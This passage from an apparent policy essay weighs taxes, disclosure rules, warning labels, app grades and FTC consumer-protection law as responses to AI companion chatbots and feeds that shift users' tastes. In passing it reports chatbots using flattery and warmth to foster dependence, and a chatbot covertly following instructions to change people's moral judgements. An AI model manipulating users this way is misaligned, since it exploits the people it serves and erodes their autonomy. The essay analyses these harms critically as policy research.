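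T = [t(x₁) + tₙ(n₁)] + … + [t(x_N) + tₙ(n_N)]

where tₙ(n) = 0 if n < n̄, and tₙ(n) = fₙ(n − n̄) if n ≥ n̄

Here nᵢ is the number of notifications the platform sends to user i, and n̄ is the number it may send free of charge. If n̄ is five a day and each additional notification costs the platform 2 cents, a user who gets eight in a day adds 6 cents to its bill.

This tax discourages long use and frequent interruption, which may help to form habits but are not themselves changes in what people want. People in the month-long ChatGPT trial became more willing to confide in an AI after talking with it for only a few minutes a day, and a tax with any plausible threshold would have raised almost nothing from their use. Someone who has always loved chess and plays online for three hours a day would cost the company a lot in tax, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

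Unlike a flat charge per minute, the threshold exempts light use. But it also leaves the company free to use any method to turn a ten-minute user into a 59-minute one. The company could also split its service into several apps so that fewer people exceed the limit on any one of them. Carnovale and Ramirez thought even this might do some good, because moving between apps gives people a natural point to stop.

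### Taxing advertising revenue

The economist Paul Romer has argued for a progressive tax on revenue from digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued for a similar tax in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024). Both proposals are meant to push companies towards subscriptions, so that they earn less from holding people's attention.

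In the model, a 10% tax on advertising revenue takes 1 from each unit of engagement, which happens to equal the best tax on all engagement. A 20% tax returns welfare to 80, and a 50% tax lowers it to 65. These figures leave out any move to subscriptions, which is the main aim of the proposals. A tax on profits would not change product design, because the features that earn the most before tax also earn the most after it.

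*To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026) argues against taxing advertising revenue. Under such a tax, a platform that promotes more harmful material but earns the same from advertisers would pay no more, and one that loses advertisers would pay less even if it did as much harm as before. The criticism is fair, and it applies even more strongly to changes in taste, because a companion app funded only by subscriptions would pay nothing however much it changed its users' tastes.

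### Taxing harmful amplification

Popa-Wyatt would instead tax platforms on what their recommender systems show. An independent regulator would list categories of harmful content, and the tax would depend on the share of content users see that falls into those categories, which Popa-Wyatt calls the harmful content exposure rate. Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh's *'Polluter Pays'* proposes that accredited auditors with access to a company's internal data calculate the rate, much as auditors now check financial accounts. YouTube already publishes a similar estimate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules.

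A company could pay less under this tax without deleting anything, by showing harmful videos to fewer people, slowing the spread of posts that suddenly become popular, or making its feed less absorbing. Of the taxes discussed so far, this one is the most likely to change how a recommender works.

One problem is that the measure is a share. If 2 of every 100 videos a user sees are harmful, the share is 2%. If the platform gets the user to watch another 100 harmless videos, the share falls to 1%, even though the user has seen just as much harmful material and spent twice as long on the platform. If the tax were a percentage of revenue that rose in proportion to this share, the bill would stay about the same while revenue doubled. Charging per harmful view would avoid this problem.

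The larger problem is that harmless content can also change what people want. A feed could gradually replace someone's interest in novels with an interest in videos about sports cars without showing any harmful videos. A chatbot's supportive replies to a lonely user would mostly look harmless to an auditor reading them one at a time. The tax would cover changes of taste only where harmful content causes them, as it may with eating disorders or extremism.

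### Taxing tokens

AI models produce text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and many companies already charge business customers by the token. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) considered a tax on tokens sold to users. As Faivre and Cen describe that work, a token tax is one of several ways for governments to raise money as more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. The others include taxes on computing power and AI services. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, like a token tax because it would penalise wasteful use of AI.

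Of these proposals, a token tax is the least related to preference change. An evening of conversation with an AI companion might use several thousand tokens, whereas an agent working on a large piece of software can use many millions, so the tax would fall mostly on work such as programming. A company could lower its tax bill by making replies shorter, but shorter replies can be just as flattering. A tax on tokens sold might also miss free chatbots entirely, because their users don't buy tokens.

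### Taxing features, or the change itself

A tax could apply directly to the features it is meant to discourage. In *Gen Alpha can't write emails to grandma without ChatGPT*, May (2026), who runs a digital wellness company, proposes taxing infinite scroll, autoplay video and "endless chat", with deductions for products that alert parents to a child's distress or have stopping points. The proposal doesn't include rates, but it is close to the tax on m in the model because a company could avoid it by removing the taxed features and keeping everything else.

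The list of taxed features is hard to write. An inspector can easily see whether a feed has an end, but a company can replace infinite scroll with a large button marked "more". "Endless chat" is even harder to define, since almost any chatbot will keep answering as long as someone writes to it. The warmth and agreement that seem to matter most in chatbots come from training and aren't contained in any single feature. A government could also ban a feature that is easy to define and does little good.

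Belgroun and colleagues suggest taxing each product according to a broader scale that rates its practices and their risks. They warn that companies will respond to whatever the scale measures. For instance, if the tax rose with the number of advertisements shown, a platform might show fewer overall but concentrate them on the people most likely to click.

The most direct approach would be to tax measured changes in taste. A company would pay for a trial that randomly gave some people its product and withheld it from others, and the tax would depend on how far the two groups' preferences differed some months later. In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues imposed an equivalent penalty on a recommender for shifting users' tastes, and it worked. A deposit might be more practical than a tax. Bornstein and Bedi mention a scheme in which AI companies would pay a deposit and get it back with interest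 if their model caused no safety problems over a set period. The maker of a companion app could pay a similar deposit, with the refund depending on the result of a trial.

This would reward the company for finding out which of its features shift tastes, which a regulator can't easily do from outside. But small measurement errors could change the charge substantially. Suppose the company paid $1 per user for each point the product added to people's wish for AI companionship, measured on a 100-point scale. With 10 million users, a 6-point effect, about the size that Kirk and colleagues found, would cost the company $60 million, and a 2-point error would raise or lower the charge by $20 million. The company would have a strong incentive to dispute the result, or to recruit trial participants who are hard to influence. The trial would also count learning that the product is good as a shift in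 taste, unless it used something like the comparison of evenings with friends described earlier.

Faivre and Cen point out that several companies are usually behind an AI product, so policymakers must also decide which one to tax. One company may train a model to be warm, while another uses it to build a companion and decides when the companion sends messages. Taxing the second company gives it a reason to change the messages, but that company may have little control over the model's warmth.

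Faivre and Cen also think taxes may be poorly suited to harms to people's rights, such as lost privacy. If people have rights over their own tastes, and no payment can make up for violating them, as Perrier assumes, then changing someone's tastes is one of those harms. A tax would let a company keep doing it as long as it was profitable.

### Who pays for a free product

The company that pays the tax may pass it on to others. In the model, a tax of 1 on all engagement costs the company 19 because what advertisers pay is fixed at 10. In practice, a platform may charge advertisers more, and advertisers may charge shoppers more. Belgroun and colleagues treat platforms as selling attention to advertisers, and note that how the tax is split between them depends on how readily each side changes what it buys or sells when the price changes. If advertisers have nowhere else to advertise, they will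 bear most of the tax. Users of a free chatbot could then pay part of it through higher prices for advertised goods such as shoes, and so could people who have never used the chatbot.

The tax could also harm users by making the product worse. The tax of 1 reduces useful features from 10 to 9, so users lose 2 from that change but gain 4 from the fall in m. A company that already earns as much as it can has no reason to show more advertisements to make up for the tax, and a tax on advertising revenue makes each extra advertisement less valuable to it.

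The theory of taxes on harmful consumption mostly assumes that consumers see the tax in the price and buy less. Cigarette taxes largely work this way. Users of a free product see no price, so a tax on the company changes behaviour only if the company changes the product or starts charging for it. Romer, Acemoglu and Johnson want companies to start charging.

The earlier example of a chatbot company shows how large the tax might need to be. The company earns $5 a month from advertising to someone who has 100 conversations, and keeps $2 of that after costs. A 10% tax on the revenue cuts this profit to $1.50. The profit from another 100 conversations falls by the same amount, so the company has a quarter less incentive to prolong use. At 40%, the company makes no profit from conversations funded by advertising.

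The company might switch to subscriptions sooner. A $20 subscription brings in $17 after costs, but perhaps only one user in 20 would pay it, so the company would earn 85 cents per current user. If it had to choose one way of charging, it would switch at a tax of about 23%. The other 19 users would then lose a service they may have valued at less than $20. Many companies offer both free and paid versions, and a tax would more likely lead them to make the free version worse.

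An advertising tax could push companies towards subscriptions, the business model that companion apps already use. Companies that switched would no longer profit from longer conversations, but they would still profit from users who are too attached to cancel. The tax therefore seems better suited to reducing compulsive use than to preventing changes in users' tastes.

### Careful users and poorer users

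A tax meant to reduce overuse also falls on people who don't overuse the product. In *Optimal Sin Taxes* (2006), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed that some tax can be worthwhile even if most people have no self-control problem. A small tax makes people without the problem give up only the use they valued least, so they lose very little, while the others avoid real harm with each unit they give up.

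Suppose that each $1 added to the hourly price of an app reduces everyone's use by one hour a week. Nine users in ten suffer no harm from the app, and the tenth suffers $2 of unforeseen harm from each hour. A tax of 20 cents an hour reduces everyone's use by 12 minutes a week. If the government returns the money to users, each of the nine loses about 2 cents a week. The tenth avoids 40 cents of harm and gives up 2 cents of enjoyment, for a gain of 38 cents, which exceeds the other nine users' combined loss of 18 cents. The best rate is 20 cents an hour, the average harm per hour across all users. A tax of $2, the full hourly harm to the tenth user, would be far too high.

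In this example everyone responds equally to the tax. If the people with the greatest problem responded least, the tax would do less good. The example also relies on users paying the tax and later thanking the regulator, which someone whose tastes had changed might not do.

Taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks take a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's, and a tax on screen time might too. Belgroun and colleagues cite research that links poverty to more time on social media and to a higher risk of internet addiction. People with more education encountered the internet's harms about as often as others, but did more to limit them.

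That pattern is a reason both to worry about such a tax and to support it. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky set out the trade-off in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019). Poorer people pay more of the tax if they use the product more, but they also gain more from it if they underestimate the harm more or cut back further. If hardly anyone cuts back, the tax mostly takes money from the poor, but if many do, the benefit to their health can outweigh what they pay, and a government that cares more about the poor may want a higher tax. For sugary drinks in the United States, the paper estimates that the best federal tax is between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce.

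The effect of taxing a free product on poorer users would depend on how companies responded. Removing taste-shifting features would help these users at no charge to them, but replacing free chatbots with $20 subscriptions would hurt the people least able to pay, including some who have little other companionship. Spending the tax revenue on those users could offset part of this harm.

### The taxes that exist

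American states and cities have enacted taxes on social media and digital advertising, but none of these taxes depends on what a product does to its users. The figures below come from ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax, orders refunds to Apple* (2026), WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026) and Reed's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026).

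| Tax | Rate | Expected revenue a year | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, digital advertising (2021) | 2.5% to 10% of revenue from advertisements shown in the state, rising with a company's global revenue | $250 million | Struck down in August 2026; state appealed in September |
| Chicago, social media | 50 cents a month for each active user after the first 100,000 | $49.2 million in 2026 | In force; lawsuit pending in September 2026 |
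| Illinois, social media | $165,000 a month for platforms with at least 1 million users in the state, plus 50 cents a month for each user above that | $200 million | Due to start on 1 January 2027; lawsuit filed in September 2026 |
| Illinois, digital advertising | 10% of receipts, for companies with more than $1 million of them in the state | $200 million to $800 million | As above |

The case for Chicago's tax comes closest to an argument about harm. Mayor Brandon Johnson justified it in his budget by citing research on social media and mental health, and he wants it to pay for mental health clinics and crisis teams. But a company owes the same 50 cents a month for a user who opens the app twice as for one who spends five hours a day on it. In the model this is a fixed charge, so v and m both stay at 10. It is also small. At the $1.09 an hour estimated from the 2020 social media experiment,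 50 cents would cover about 28 minutes of overuse. If anything, the tax gives a company a slight reason to drop its least active users, who may bring in less than that.

The tax has raised more than the city expected. Reed reports that the forecast for 2026 rose from $31 million to $49.2 million. At $6 per user a year, that implies at least 8 million taxable accounts in a city of about 2.7 million people, so the tax must count many residents several times. High revenue is welcome if the goal is to fund clinics, but for a corrective tax it can be a sign that companies have found it easier to pay than to change. In this case, the increase probably just reflects that nobody knew how many accounts there were.

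The state tax has a similar design but a sharper threshold. Reaching 1 million Illinois users costs a platform almost $2 million a year, so a platform just below that number has a reason to stay there. Small companion apps would escape both taxes even if they counted as social media.

Legal challenges to a digital advertising tax can last for years. Maryland has collected $536 million from its tax since 2022 but has been unable to spend it during the litigation, according to WCBM's *Maryland's $536M digital ad tax ruling* (2026). The law also tried to stop companies from passing the tax on to customers as a separate charge, but a federal appeals court struck that part down as a restriction on speech, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026). A state may therefore be able to tax advertising but not stop companies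 from telling customers that the tax raised their prices.

On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock in three cases over the state's digital ad tax. Its order in *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) concerned the tax Peacock had paid for 2022. The court held that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from taxing online commerce if they don't tax similar commerce offline. It also found that the tax interfered with interstate commerce and denied companies due process. In one of the cases, according to PwC (2026), the court found that an exemption for broadcast news media violated the First Amendment. The state appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

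The industry group NetChoice relies on the same federal law in its suits against Chicago and Illinois. The law is a problem for any state that wants to tax influence on tastes. The Maryland court saw little difference, at least for now, between online advertisements and billboards. A state could respond that a billboard doesn't talk to people or adapt to what they say. That argument would be more convincing for a tax on those features than for a tax on advertising revenue in general. The exemption ruling suggests another risk for Popa-Wyatt's levy, which would set different rates for different content.

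Countries outside the United States don't face these obstacles, but they offer few precedents. In 2018, Uganda introduced a tax on social media users, which Belgroun and colleagues say was aimed more at silencing critics than at protecting anyone. They see a better model in the noise charges that airlines pay at some French airports, which fund measures against noise.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts only states and cities, so Congress could still pass a national tax. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxation because the Senate can pass tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other AI laws would need 60 votes. But reconciliation is for measures that change the budget. If companies redesigned their products to avoid a tax, it would raise little money and might be less likely to qualify than a blunt tax that left products unchanged.

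## Does telling users about the influence protect them?

A warning that a product may change people's tastes can help them decide whether to start using it. It does much less for people whose tastes have already changed, because their problem is no longer a lack of information.

In the earlier example, a $20 month with a companion chatbot was worth $30 to a user but later took $15 from her enjoyment of time with friends. Someone who knew this in advance would turn the chatbot down. But if the user has already given up Fridays with her friends, learning that she used to enjoy their company more doesn't make her enjoy it more now, so she will probably open the app again next Friday. The news would help mainly if she wished she had her old tastes back, since she might then try a long break.

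Even a well-timed warning can fail if it describes the average user. Suppose only one user in ten will suffer the $15 loss, and nobody knows who. An accurate warning lowers the expected gain from a month's subscription from $10 to $8.50, so everyone still subscribes and the unlucky tenth still lose $5 each. To protect them, the company would have to tell people whether they are likely to be in that tenth. Belgroun and colleagues cite a principle closer to this, under which users get constantly updated feedback on how they are using a system.

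People may also know about an effect and neglect it, as participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's social media experiment did with their own habits. They would have learned little from a notice about habits.

### What chatbot companies have to tell users

Laws and proposals on transparency cover four rather different duties:

- telling users that they are talking to an AI
- telling them that somebody has paid for part of an answer
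- warning them that they may become dependent on the product
- reporting to regulators or researchers what the company designed the product to achieve and what its own tests found

Users learn something about their future tastes only from the warning about dependence. The main laws on chatbots mostly require companies to say that the chatbot is an AI.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | New York, Section 1702 |
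|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a notice | Everyone, unless it is obvious | Everyone, if a reasonable person would be misled; all users known to be minors | Everyone |
| When | By the first interaction | For known minors, also every three hours of continuing use | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours of continuing use |
| What it states | That this is an AI | That this is an AI; for minors, also to take a break | That the user isn't communicating with a human |
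| Status | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Signed in October 2025; yearly reports start in July 2027 | In effect since 5 November 2025 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | At least $1,000 per violation, to people it injures | Up to $15,000 a day |

The European rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception is narrow under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), there must be "almost no doubt left", and a vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, explains that a company can't hide the notice in its terms of use and a chatbot must answer clearly when a user asks whether it is an AI. The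 Commission's guidelines also recommend repeating the notice during long use.

Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the guidelines cover AI companions and robotic pets, but not recommender systems, because recommender systems don't hold a conversation. A feed that gradually changes what people want to watch therefore doesn't have to carry the notice.

California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition seems to include general assistants, which matters because most people who use AI for companionship use those. An earlier version of the bill dealt more directly with influence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee,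 it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law contains no such rule.

New York's law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025), requires reminders for adults too, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The law firm Manatt notes in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* that users can't sue.

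California's reminder to take a break appears after three hours of chatbot use. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes. A teenager who used it for that long every day would never see the reminder. In September 2026 California went further and enacted time limits for minors who use chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

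### People grow attached to chatbots they know are chatbots

Participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial knew that they were talking to ChatGPT, and they still became more willing to choose an AI for personal conversations. A notice disclosing that it was an AI would have given them no new information. Companion apps even advertise that they are AI. Claypool quotes Replika's website, which promotes "The AI companion who cares".

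Scepticism doesn't seem to prevent attachment either. In a survey of more than 1,000 teenagers that Claypool cites, most were sceptical of AI companions, yet 21% found talking to them as satisfying as talking to real friends, and another 10% found it more satisfying. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying users. The people who protested knew they were talking to an AI and wanted a particular version of it.

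Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people can know that something is an AI and still start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process. If he is right, a reminder could work without telling users anything new. That is plausible, but his claim is about repeated interruptions over weeks or months, and research on labels has mostly tested single messages. Reminders could also do some harm, since someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen may feel worse when told that it isn't a person.

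A separate bill in the New York Senate would have required companies to add that the chatbot is "unable to feel human emotion". This would at least address a belief that the products appear to change. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of using relationship-seeking AI made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious.

### Labels and persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a Stanford experiment, gave people messages about public policies that were randomly labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. The messages moved people's views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was,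 or whether they intended to share it.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people rated the source as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since people can call an argument weak and still change their opinion after reading it.

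The survey also describes experiments in which telling readers that an AI wrote a message made very little difference if the message matched their personality. This is discouraging for chatbots, which routinely adapt to each user.

Labels on authorship probably do so little because a reader who finds an argument convincing has no strong reason to drop it on learning that software wrote it. A notice about motive might do more. In the small experiment on moral judgements described earlier, participants didn't notice that a chatbot was following instructions to change their views. A notice such as "this chatbot has instructions to make you judge these cases more strictly" would have given them a fact that most people would want to take into account. The authorship experiments didn't test a notice of that kind. They also measured opinions about policy after a single message, so their results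 may not apply to tastes that form over months.

### Paid answers

Labels for paid content do disclose motive to users, and even some critics of other notices support them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) wants chatbots to follow the rules that already apply to search engines and influencers. The Federal Trade Commission expects search engines to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, and influencers to say when a brand has given them money or free products. Utah already requires advertising disclosures on mental-health chatbots.

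Such a label works well when it can be attached to a specific suggestion. If a user asks about running shoes and a manufacturer has paid for one of the suggestions, the chatbot can mark that one. But Senator Ed Markey, whose bill would ban advertising on chatbots for young people, argues that the way a company trains its model may also subtly steer users towards some products. In that case there may be no particular sentence that anyone paid for. The same is true if a company that makes its money from advertising ends up with a slightly more absorbing chatbot. Labelling the paid shoe suggestion would not tell users that the chatbot had changed how much they want to talk to it.

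### Warnings about dependence

Ambrose mainly objects that most users ignore warning labels, and that children and many adults don't understand the ones they read. On this view, chatbot warnings would be like cookie banners, which nearly everyone clicks away. Ambrose also opposes mandatory break reminders, because streaming services are free to choose whether to ask if anyone is still watching.

The comparison to cookie notices is fair for notices that appear every day. But inattention can't explain the Stanford result, where people took in the labels and believed them. Larger type would help if nobody reads a warning, but not if the warning is irrelevant to the reader's decision.

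A warning about dependence may work better than a label on authorship because it addresses the influence itself. Belgroun and colleagues cite research on smoking in which information had only limited effects on individual behavior, though graphic labels may have made other measures more effective. They also suggest that information can prepare the public to debate stronger rules. Cigarette warnings, however, describe a large and well-established harm. An honest warning for a chatbot would have to be something like: "In a month-long trial, the share of people who would choose a human to confide in fell by ten points among those who discussed personal topics. Researchers don't know how long this lasts or how much of it is a change in taste." Few people would read that on a login page, and a shorter version would probably overstate the evidence.

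In the United States, a warning that claims too much is also a legal problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Since a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court has given states more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product than to require other messages.

Several states have passed laws requiring mental health warnings on social media, and the industry group NetChoice is fighting them on this ground. Minnesota's law puts the warning at the login page, which NetChoice argues turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). In its complaint, NetChoice calls the effect of social media on mental health a "highly controversial topic" and points to the scholarly debate (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning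 Label Law*, 2026). By mid-November 2026 NetChoice had also sued over New York's warning law, which hadn't yet taken effect. A court has blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). California's governor signed a bill on warning labels in October 2025 (Rowe, 2025, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*).

If these arguments succeed, American states will find it easiest to require the notices that do the least to protect people's tastes. "You are talking to an AI" is factual and hardly anyone disputes it, but a new user would need to know that "this app may make you enjoy your friends less," which a company could dispute for years. Better evidence would help, because a warning that reported the result of a large and careful trial would be much closer to a plain statement of fact.

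### Grading apps from A to E

Belgroun and colleagues propose a label that takes less effort to read. Their AI-Score, shown in app stores, would grade each AI application with a coloured letter for how well it respects users' autonomy, privacy and well-being. They modelled it on Nutri-Score, the letter grade on the front of food packages in parts of Europe.

| Grade | What it would mean |
|---|---|
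| A | Respects users' time, emotion-neutral, fully transparent |
| B | Minor attention hooks, clear controls for users |
| C | Some addictive design, basic safeguards |
| D | Manipulative design that limits users' autonomy |
| E | Emotionally manipulative, opaque about data, high risk of addiction |

Session limits, "do not disturb" modes, clear consent, and decisions that outsiders can audit would raise the grade. Autoplay, infinite scroll, frequent notifications, hidden tracking, and content meant to provoke anger would lower it.

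An inspector with a phone can easily check whether videos start by themselves, how many notifications arrive in a week and which settings are on by default. Flattery takes more work to check, but testers can send the same messages to many models and compare the replies, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with 54 of them. That shows how a model behaves at the start of a conversation, and it may behave differently with someone it has talked to for months. A product's effect on its users' tastes is the hardest thing to grade, because measuring it takes a long trial with a comparison group.

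I think requiring a product to be "emotion-neutral" to earn an A is too strict and would make the grade less useful for AI companions.

A chatbot that comforts someone after a funeral isn't neutral about emotion, and few people would want it to be. No companion app would earn an A under this standard, so the grade would do little to separate careful apps from exploitative ones.

A single letter grade also combines things that users may want to know separately. If one app scores 9 out of 10 for privacy and 3 for avoiding dependence, and another scores 3 and 9, both average 6 and get the same letter. A company with a habit-forming product could raise its grade by improving its privacy settings, which may well be cheaper than making the product less habit-forming. Separate grades would avoid this but make the label more complicated.

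Grades do have one advantage over taxes, which is that they can tolerate more measurement error. A two-point error in measuring a change in taste could add millions of dollars to a company's tax bill. If each letter covered four points, the same error would move a product by at most one letter.

A grade might also change products even if few people read it. Belgroun and colleagues point to evidence that Nutri-Score may encourage food companies to change their recipes, and a developer might similarly drop autoplay to avoid a D. That depends on a bad grade driving customers away, which it may not do if people like what lowers the grade. Someone looking for a devoted companion could even see a high risk of attachment as a reason to choose the product.

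### Reports to regulators

The objection that nobody reads labels doesn't apply to reports written for regulators, whose job is to read them. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that enforcing Europe's existing rules on AI companions will be nearly impossible without systematic monitoring of addictive and manipulative design. Regulators can't see the harm from outside because it happens in private conversations and affects users unevenly. Research is difficult too, because studying a chatbot in a clinical setting would legally make it a medical device. Goutbeek wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to provide for independent assessments of companion design, modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results.

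Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. If a company with 10 million users gave a warmer version of its chatbot to a random 1% of them for three months, the trial would include 100,000 people, about 70 times as many as the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A regulator would have a much better basis for a tax, a grade or a ban if the company had to report how use differed between these users and the rest, and what it hoped the change would achieve. Usage data alone wouldn't show whether people's tastes had changed, but the company could ask both groups the same survey questions.

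The reports that California will require from July 2027 are much narrower. Companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report on dependence, time spent or design goals. Even on suicide risk, the number of referrals is hard to interpret. If two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one detects and refers 900 of them while the other detects and refers 100, the first company's product will appear more dangerous because the company is more careful.

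If companies only had to report test results, a company that never tested for dependence would have nothing to report, so the duty would also have to specify tests that every large company must run. Companies might challenge the duty in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Usage figures and trial results involve fewer matters of opinion, so a duty to report them should be easier to defend.

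## Can consumer-protection law forbid manipulative design?

Consumer-protection law can forbid designs that trick people out of money, and regulators have won billions of dollars from companies that used them. The usual target is manipulative design, which steers users by deceiving them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Many laws and studies call it "dark patterns". Unlike a label, a ban protects people who would never have read the label. But most of these rules protect people's ability to act on their existing preferences, so they do much less about products that change those preferences.

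### The American test of an unfair practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Under section 5(n) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

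- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury

The FTC's unfairness test is similar to the reasoning behind a tax on smoke, since it compares the harm an activity does with the good it does. The condition about avoiding the injury also addresses the objection that users agreed to the product, because the FTC has to leave the decision to users if they can see an injury coming and easily avoid it.

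Under the unfairness test, unlike an economist's test, the company's profit doesn't count as a benefit unless competition passes it on to consumers. In the earlier model of a company that adds useful features (v) and taste-shifting features (m) to a chatbot, each unit of m harms users by 4 and gives them no benefit, so all ten units would be unfair. A ban on m would turn users' loss of 20 into a gain of 20, which is better for them than any of the taxes, but it would cut the company's profit from 100 to 50. Total welfare would be 70, compared with 80 without intervention and 88 with a tax of 4 on m. Whether the ban is a good idea therefore depends on how much the company's profit should count relative to its users' welfare.

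A changed taste complicates all three conditions. The user who gave up Fridays with her friends for a companion app is $17 an evening worse off by her old tastes but $1 better off by her new ones, so by her new tastes she has no injury. Even by her old tastes, her injury is hard to count as substantial. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, on which Congress based the test, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm won't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The only money she has lost is the $5 fee, which she agreed to pay.

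She could also have avoided the injury by closing the app on any evening. At first she had no reason to, because she didn't see the change coming, and later she didn't want to. The $16 of enjoyment she now gets from an evening with the app counts as a benefit in the company's favour, so a company can strengthen its defence by making people fonder of its product. The clearest externality in the case is her friends' loss of time with her, but the test covers injury to consumers, and her friends may not qualify because they never used the app.

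### Accidental costumes and a long goodbye

The FTC's main cases about manipulative design involved people paying for things they didn't want. In its work on chatbots, the FTC has so far issued demands for information.

| | Conduct | Legal basis | Result | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, 2022 | Confusing buttons that led to accidental purchases; locking the accounts of people who disputed charges | Unfair practices | $245 million in refunds | Money |
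| Amazon Prime, 2025 | Enrolling people without clear consent; making it hard to cancel | Unfair practices and a 2010 law on online subscriptions | $1.5 billion in refunds, $1 billion penalty | Money, and some time |
| Companion chatbots, 2025 | None alleged | Power to study an industry | Orders to seven companies | Possible harm to children and teenagers |
| AI companies, 2026 | Possible breaches of consumer law | Power over unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation continues | None alleged publicly |

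Epic's game *Fortnite* let players buy a costume or a dance by pressing a single button, and its button layout was inconsistent. According to the FTC, the game charged players who were only trying to wake it from sleep mode or preview an item. Amazon's staff called the process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's epic, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to refund an estimated 35 million people an average of about $43 each.

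The injury was easy to value in both cases because the design hadn't changed what people wanted. Someone who pays $15 for a month of Prime that she never meant to buy has lost up to $15. If Amazon had instead made her want Prime, she would have had nothing to complain about, and the FTC would have had no obvious sum to ask for.

A second case against Epic is closer to the problem of AI companions. It was mainly about children's privacy, for which Epic paid a $275 million penalty, but the FTC also argued that leaving voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers was unfair. Strangers had bullied and harassed some of them. Epic had to turn the chat off by default. The FTC has therefore used the unfairness test against a default setting over a psychological injury. However, the harm was in particular things that other people said to children, which is easier to prove than a gradual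 loss of interest in one's friends.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. Its questions included how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harmful effects before and after release. The orders were part of an industry study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting wrongdoing. The answers could supply some of the evidence that outside researchers lack.

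The FTC went further in 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer-protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Neither report suggests that the FTC is looking at changes in users' tastes. But the investigation shows that the agency thinks its general powers reach AI models, and Anthropic has said the investigation could change how its models are designed.

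### Distorted decisions in European law

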